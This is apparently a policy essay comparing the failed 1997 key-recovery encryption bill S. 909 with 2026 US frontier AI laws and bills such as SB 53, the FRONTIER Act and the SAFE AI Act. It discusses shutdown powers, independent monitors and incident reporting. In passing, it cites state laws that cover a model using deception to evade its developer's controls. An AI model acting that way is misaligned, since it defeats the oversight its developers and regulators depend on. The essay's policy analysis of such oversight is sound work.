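OpenAI's blueprint proposes a purchasing rule more like the one in S. 909, a procurement gate that would use federal contracts to encourage companies to have their models assessed. In comments on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that CAISI's capacity would limit how well the gate worked, because the agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. Axios reported that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year for the administration's own AI plan. S. 909 would have placed a similar burden on the Commerce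 Secretary, who would have had to decide which key recovery systems qualified.

### State duties to publish and report

Unlike S. 909, state AI laws now require companies to tell the public how they manage the dangers of their products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills from California, New York and Michigan and found that state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047.

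Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Most of these incidents involve actual harm, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

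New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus around published safety frameworks, which is plausible given that OpenAI's blueprint treats the three state laws as a foundation.

These laws leave most decisions about releasing a model to its developer, but California may go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the state unveiled proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

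### Federal bills on testing, approval and liability

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House with four others on 23 July 2026, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Its duties grew with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

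- Any developer of a model above 10^26 calculations had to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it deployed the model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending also had to publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending also had to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a Commerce Department licence, to check its safety measures continuously.

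The assessor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack. Each violation of the reporting and assessment duties could cost up to $1 million a day, while S. 909 set a limit of $100,000 per violation.

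The verification organisations somewhat resemble the registered key recovery agents in S. 909. In both schemes, private firms do a job the government wants done, under Commerce Department supervision. But key recovery agents could choose whether to register, and registration brought legal protection, whereas the largest AI developers would have to hire a licensed assessor.

The July bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. S. 909, by contrast, allowed no court review of a refused export licence. The July bill made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on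 grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented a repeat of the June directive, although Commerce could have argued that it was acting on a different ground, the risk from foreign military intelligence.

Trahan released a revised version of the July bill in November. The original would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but the revision would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards, and note that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

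Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, and independent organisations would do the testing. S. 909 would have required permission only for exports.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. In their November outline, the sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and said states could adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models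 before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew, or to keep humans involved in developing them.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. S. 909, by contrast, would have protected registered firms from liability if they followed the rules.

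Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, including most of the new duties for companies, would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the emergency powers would be available almost immediately.

None of the federal bills is likely to pass in the few weeks before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any that do not pass will lapse, as S. 909 did, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had influenced their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

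### The measures beside S. 909

| Measure | Main duty | How binding | Nearest provision of S. 909 | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Ability to shut a model down | Mandate | None; sections 202–205 required a feature only where federal money was involved | Vetoed 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system | Mandate | None, as for SB 1047 | Introduced July 2026 |
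| Chip Security Act | Location checks in exported AI chips | Condition of export; applies to chip companies | Section 304, easier export with key recovery | Introduced May 2025 |
| June 2026 executive order | Early government access to covered models | Voluntary, with outside pressure | Section 103, voluntary participation | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Commerce directive to Anthropic | Licence before foreign access to Fable and Mythos | Mandate on one company | Section 306, power to prohibit exports | Ended 30 June 2026 |
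| Pentagon dispute with Anthropic | Acceptance of any lawful military use | Condition of sale, then a supply chain designation | Section 202, rules for federal purchases | Designated February 2026; early court rulings split |
| OpenAI's procurement gate | Assessment of models | Condition of federal contracts | Section 202 | Company proposal |
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework and incident reports | Mandate | None | In force |
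| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework and incident reports | Mandate | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports, audits and outside assessment | Mandate, growing with company size | None for developers; registration of key recovery agents loosely resembles licensing of assessors | Revised November 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Mandate | Section 307, individual licences, for exports only | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
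| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, safety standards and liability | Mandate | None for testing; sections 501–502 limited liability | Discussion draft |

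## Why the bill failed and whether those reasons apply to AI

No Senate roll call shows which argument defeated S. 909. The FBI's director thought the bill too weak and much of the software industry thought it too strong, so few people were eager to push it. Most of the evidence about why the bill failed concerns the wider key recovery policy. Opponents argued that the policy would make computer systems less secure, that criminals could get other products, that American companies would lose sales abroad, and that the export rules violated freedom of speech. Opponents of a mandate on AI developers could make all four arguments.

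### Security

In May 1997, a month before the senators introduced the bill, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists published a report on the dangers of key recovery. They included Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key encryption, and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip. In the second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues explained that much of the risk came from government demands that ordinary businesses did not share. Governments wanted access at any hour, almost immediately and without the user's knowledge, and they wanted key recovery in all encryption, including encryption of phone calls.

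A business that only wants insurance against lost keys can put a spare in a bank's safe deposit box, and the bank can take a day to check who is asking for it. A key recovery agent serving the police would have to answer thousands of agencies quickly, probably over a network, and without alerting the key's owner, the person most likely to notice a fraudulent request. The agent would also hold keys for many customers, so one theft could expose them all. A secure phone can create a new key for each call and destroy it afterwards, so that nobody can decrypt a recording later. Key recovery would remove that protection because someone would have to keep the key.

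"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" also objected to tying key recovery to certificates, as section 405 of S. 909 would have done. A thief who broke into a key recovery agent might obtain thousands of customers' secret keys. Breaking into a certificate authority would let the thief forge certificates but would not expose any customer's secret key, because the authority handles only public keys.

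Abelson and colleagues accepted that small key recovery systems for a company's own files already worked, and they did not claim that key recovery could never work more broadly. Critics replied that members of the Key Recovery Alliance, an industry group, were already developing products. Abelson and colleagues answered that many of these products had narrow uses. They added that the government's export specifications covered only whether authorized people could recover a key, which is a much easier problem than keeping everyone else out.

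This argument probably did not decide the matter. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study by Jarvis and Martin at Royal Holloway, University of London, draws on 2021 interviews with eleven people who had taken part in the dispute. One was Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the industry-funded group that had coordinated the 1997 report. He said the report "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing. Trust us." But Jarvis and Martin concluded that technical criticism had at most a minor effect, because officials could admit that key recovery created a weakness and still think police access was worth it.

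NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, makes a similar argument about AI chips and cites Clipper as a precedent. It warns that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would give hackers a single point to attack in processors that also run MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells these chips around the world and would lose business if foreign buyers distrusted them. Even so, an attacker who gained control of such a switch could do great damage. But the argument does not apply to every chip control. The Chip Security Act would require location checks, and a chip can report its location without accepting a shutdown command.

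Testing and reporting duties create much less of this kind of weakness. A company that publishes a safety framework gives nobody a new way into its models. Incident reports need more care, since a file describing working jailbreaks would interest spies. Outside testing adds people who could leak a model or its secrets, and the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, working inside the companies, would increase that risk. But the developer would know the evaluators were there and could supervise their access, whereas under the 1997 bill a key's owner would not know that a key recovery agent had released it.

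The danger from an off switch depends on who controls it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so requiring it by law to keep that ability adds little risk. A remote switch inside published model weights would be much more like the Clipper chip.

### Substitutes

A September 1997 survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which Nunno cites, found 653 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. Of these, 275 used the Data Encryption Standard, the American government's 56-bit method. An industry group had counted 143 foreign products in 1993, although the two surveys may have used different methods.

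American companies could also move production abroad. In March 1998 the American firm Network Associates announced that a Swiss company had used specifications from a printed book to develop a version of PGP, Network Associates' 128-bit encryption program. U.S. law prohibited exporting the program but not the book.

Officials replied that few people used strong products without key recovery, and that later products with key recovery would replace them. The first claim was plausible, since several people Jarvis and Martin interviewed remembered PGP as far too difficult for ordinary users. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief counsel, said the agency did not worry much about amateur software because it expected amateurs to make mistakes it could exploit. He said the NSA would gladly have settled for a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would write encryption software.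 Its real concern was strong encryption in popular commercial products, which the count of 653 does not measure.

For AI, the obvious substitutes are open-weight models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that they are more like encryption than uranium centrifuges, because anyone can copy a file. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) draw the same parallel with the encryption controls of the 1990s.

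Woodward and Rogoyski also report that one substitute, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still trailed the best closed models as of July 2026. British and American government testers compared them after switching off the closed models' safeguards. In a test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which could still be useful to a determined attacker, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

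Frontier models are much harder to produce than encryption software. Philip Zimmermann could write PGP himself, but training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such models. Most customers also use the strongest models over the Internet, so a government can cut them off by ordering the developer to end their access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 directive as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". The government could not have withdrawn PGP from its foreign users this way.

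That advantage shrinks with time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today will need about an eighth as many in two years. Rules that limit access to a particular capability therefore delay its spread, perhaps only briefly.

Gomes would use the time to put controls in hardware, since governments can track chips more easily than files. He concedes that smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips in about eight months, and that older chips without controls would stay in use for years. He recognises that a government could use such controls to watch legitimate research or shut down companies it disliked. He suggests requiring cryptographic signatures from several parties for any shutdown order. This partly answers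 NVIDIA's objection about a single point of failure, though each party would have a signing key to protect.

In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) also thinks that whether these reasons apply to AI depends on hardware. He calls encryption a "cautionary tale" and warns against rules that depend on controlling the spread of model weights. If people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers, he expects aggressive controls to fail and harm the economy. But if such models need scarce resources and equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the system for controlling nuclear technology may be a better guide.

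An AI rule might try to keep a capability away from hostile users, or it might make a developer take care with its own product. None of these writers separates the two purposes. The availability of substitutes is a strong objection to the first kind of rule, as it was to key recovery, which a criminal could escape completely by switching to a Swiss encryption product. It is a much weaker objection to the second kind, because requiring an American developer to test its models for dangerous behaviour can still prevent accidents with those models, whatever Moonshot releases.

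### The cost to American companies

In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that existing encryption policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. According to Nunno, the estimate included lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that relied on them, savings that businesses would miss, and indirect effects throughout the economy. The top of the range is nearly three times the bottom, and much of the total depends on guesses about how electronic commerce would grow. The government changed the policy within months, so nobody could check the forecast.

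The estimate helped an already large campaign. More than a hundred companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy on 4 March 1998, the day McCain and Kerrey announced their revisions. The coalition included Microsoft, Netscape, the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America, so senators of either party could find a member they trusted.

Industry was not fully united. Eleven companies founded the Key Recovery Alliance in 1996, and by 1998 it had more than sixty members, including IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard. Some companies belonged to both groups. James Barksdale, the head of Netscape, opposed the government's policy but said it had succeeded in pushing companies to develop key recovery.

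But joining the alliance was weak evidence of support, because the 1996 export rule rewarded companies that promised to develop key recovery. The encryption company RSA was a founding member, yet its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in September 1997 that the FBI's proposal was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help, while others just did not want to refuse the government outright.

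Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's economic argument was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said everyone understood that the policy could not work if companies did not want it to. Foreign governments strengthened the companies' case in 1997, when the OECD declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it.

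Only one interviewee, Richard George of the NSA, thought industry had little influence. Baker agreed that the argument about foreign customers had worked but doubted it was sound. He said nobody had looked closely at whether foreigners would refuse the products, and suggested that a company selling in Turkey could have kept the keys there, under the jurisdiction of Turkish courts.

This is good evidence, with some limits. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and interviewed eleven, more than twenty years after the events. They studied the policy as a whole and place its end around late 1997, when S. 909 was still pending and the Commerce Department was still approving companies' key recovery plans. But their conclusion fits what happened next, as companies largely stopped pressing for a law once they got the export relief they wanted.

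AI companies disagree more openly. In July 2026, after reports that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and IBM published a defence of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski they were arguing the opposite in Washington that same week. Companies that sell access to closed models can gain from restrictions on free competitors. No large software company appears to have had as much to gain from key recovery. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI can therefore find allies in the industry, but these allies will favour rules that hurt their rivals.

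The argument about foreign sales applies to some AI measures much more than others. Key recovery made a product worse for a foreign buyer, because American police might be able to read the buyer's data. A German manufacturer loses nothing when an AI developer sends an incident report to an office in California. Export licences and shutdown orders, however, can cut off foreign buyers' access to a model. After the June directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Developers could also lose sales under a bill that requires approval before release, such as the MONITOR Act, if foreign competitors released similar models while the developers waited for approval.

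Vermeer concludes more broadly that governments should avoid policies that set national security against economic strength. He also notes that encryption probably posed a smaller security risk than those people now consider for AI. If that is right, a government could reasonably accept greater drawbacks in a rule that reduces the risk from AI than it should have accepted in key recovery. It would still have to show that the rule worked.

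### Free speech

Daniel Bernstein wrote a short program called Snuffle, which turned a legally exportable tool for checking data into a way to encrypt it. He spent several years asking for permission to export the program, then sued. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in California ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. She later struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. She objected, among other things, that the rules set no deadline for officials and provided no review by a court.

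When the Commerce Department took over encryption exports, Patel ruled against its rules as well, but the government obtained a stay while it appealed. An appeals panel agreed with her in May 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The January 2000 regulations came out before the rehearing. In Washington, Judge Charles Richey had dismissed a similar case in 1996, brought by the engineer Phil Karn, who wanted to export a disk of source code from a book that had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas.

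S. 909 would have addressed only part of Patel's criticism, because it set a deadline for licence decisions but barred courts from reviewing them. Some senators took the constitutional questions seriously. In March 1998, John Ashcroft's subcommittee held a hearing mainly on whether the Constitution allowed the government to require key recovery, although S. 909 would not have required it.

The cases seem to have had less influence inside the administration. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that policy papers for the president and senior officials never mentioned the cases as relevant to key escrow, but George thought the rulings were the main reason the policy ended. Vermeer says that legislation and First Amendment cases together weakened the export controls. The cases may have contributed, but Congress passed none of the bills that would have relaxed those controls.

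It is unclear how far the Bernstein rulings would protect model weights. Programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a text. A developer could answer that scientists publish weights so that others can study and build on them. If courts accepted that, a law requiring approval before anyone published an open-weight model would closely resemble the rules Patel struck down. The argument is weaker for a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access, although the company might claim that its model's answers are speech.

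Reporting laws such as SB 53 require companies to speak instead of stopping them from speaking, which Bernstein's case did not address. American courts generally give governments more room to require factual statements from businesses than to require opinions. A report that a model evaded its controls on a certain date looks factual. A framework setting out how much catastrophic risk a company considers acceptable is closer to opinion, so a company challenging SB 53 would probably start with the framework requirement.

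### The wiretap law that did pass

A good explanation of why key recovery failed should also explain why Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the 1994 wiretap law for phone companies.

By this test, the security risk is a weak explanation for the bill's failure. In CALEA, Congress required equipment that lets the police listen to calls, even though it also gives intruders something to attack. The comparison is imperfect because a phone company could already listen to ordinary calls on its own network, while encryption was meant to keep out everyone except the people communicating. Even so, CALEA supports Jarvis and Martin's view that a security risk alone would not have stopped the government.

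Substitutes and lost sales better explain why CALEA passed and the encryption bill failed. A caller in Ohio could not switch to a Swiss company for local service, and American carriers had few foreign customers to lose. Callers' one alternative was to encrypt their own calls, which Congress continued to allow. Free speech explains little, because CALEA did not require anyone to get permission before publishing.

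One law proves little, but it helps sort the AI proposals. Developers of closed frontier models resemble phone companies because there are few of them and they run the service on computers they control. They also resemble the software companies of 1997 because they sell worldwide and have foreign competitors close behind. A duty to report incidents or keep an off switch for a hosted model is closer to CALEA than to key recovery. An open-weight model on a customer's own computer is more like a call the customer encrypted, and SB 1047 exempted copies outside the developer's control.
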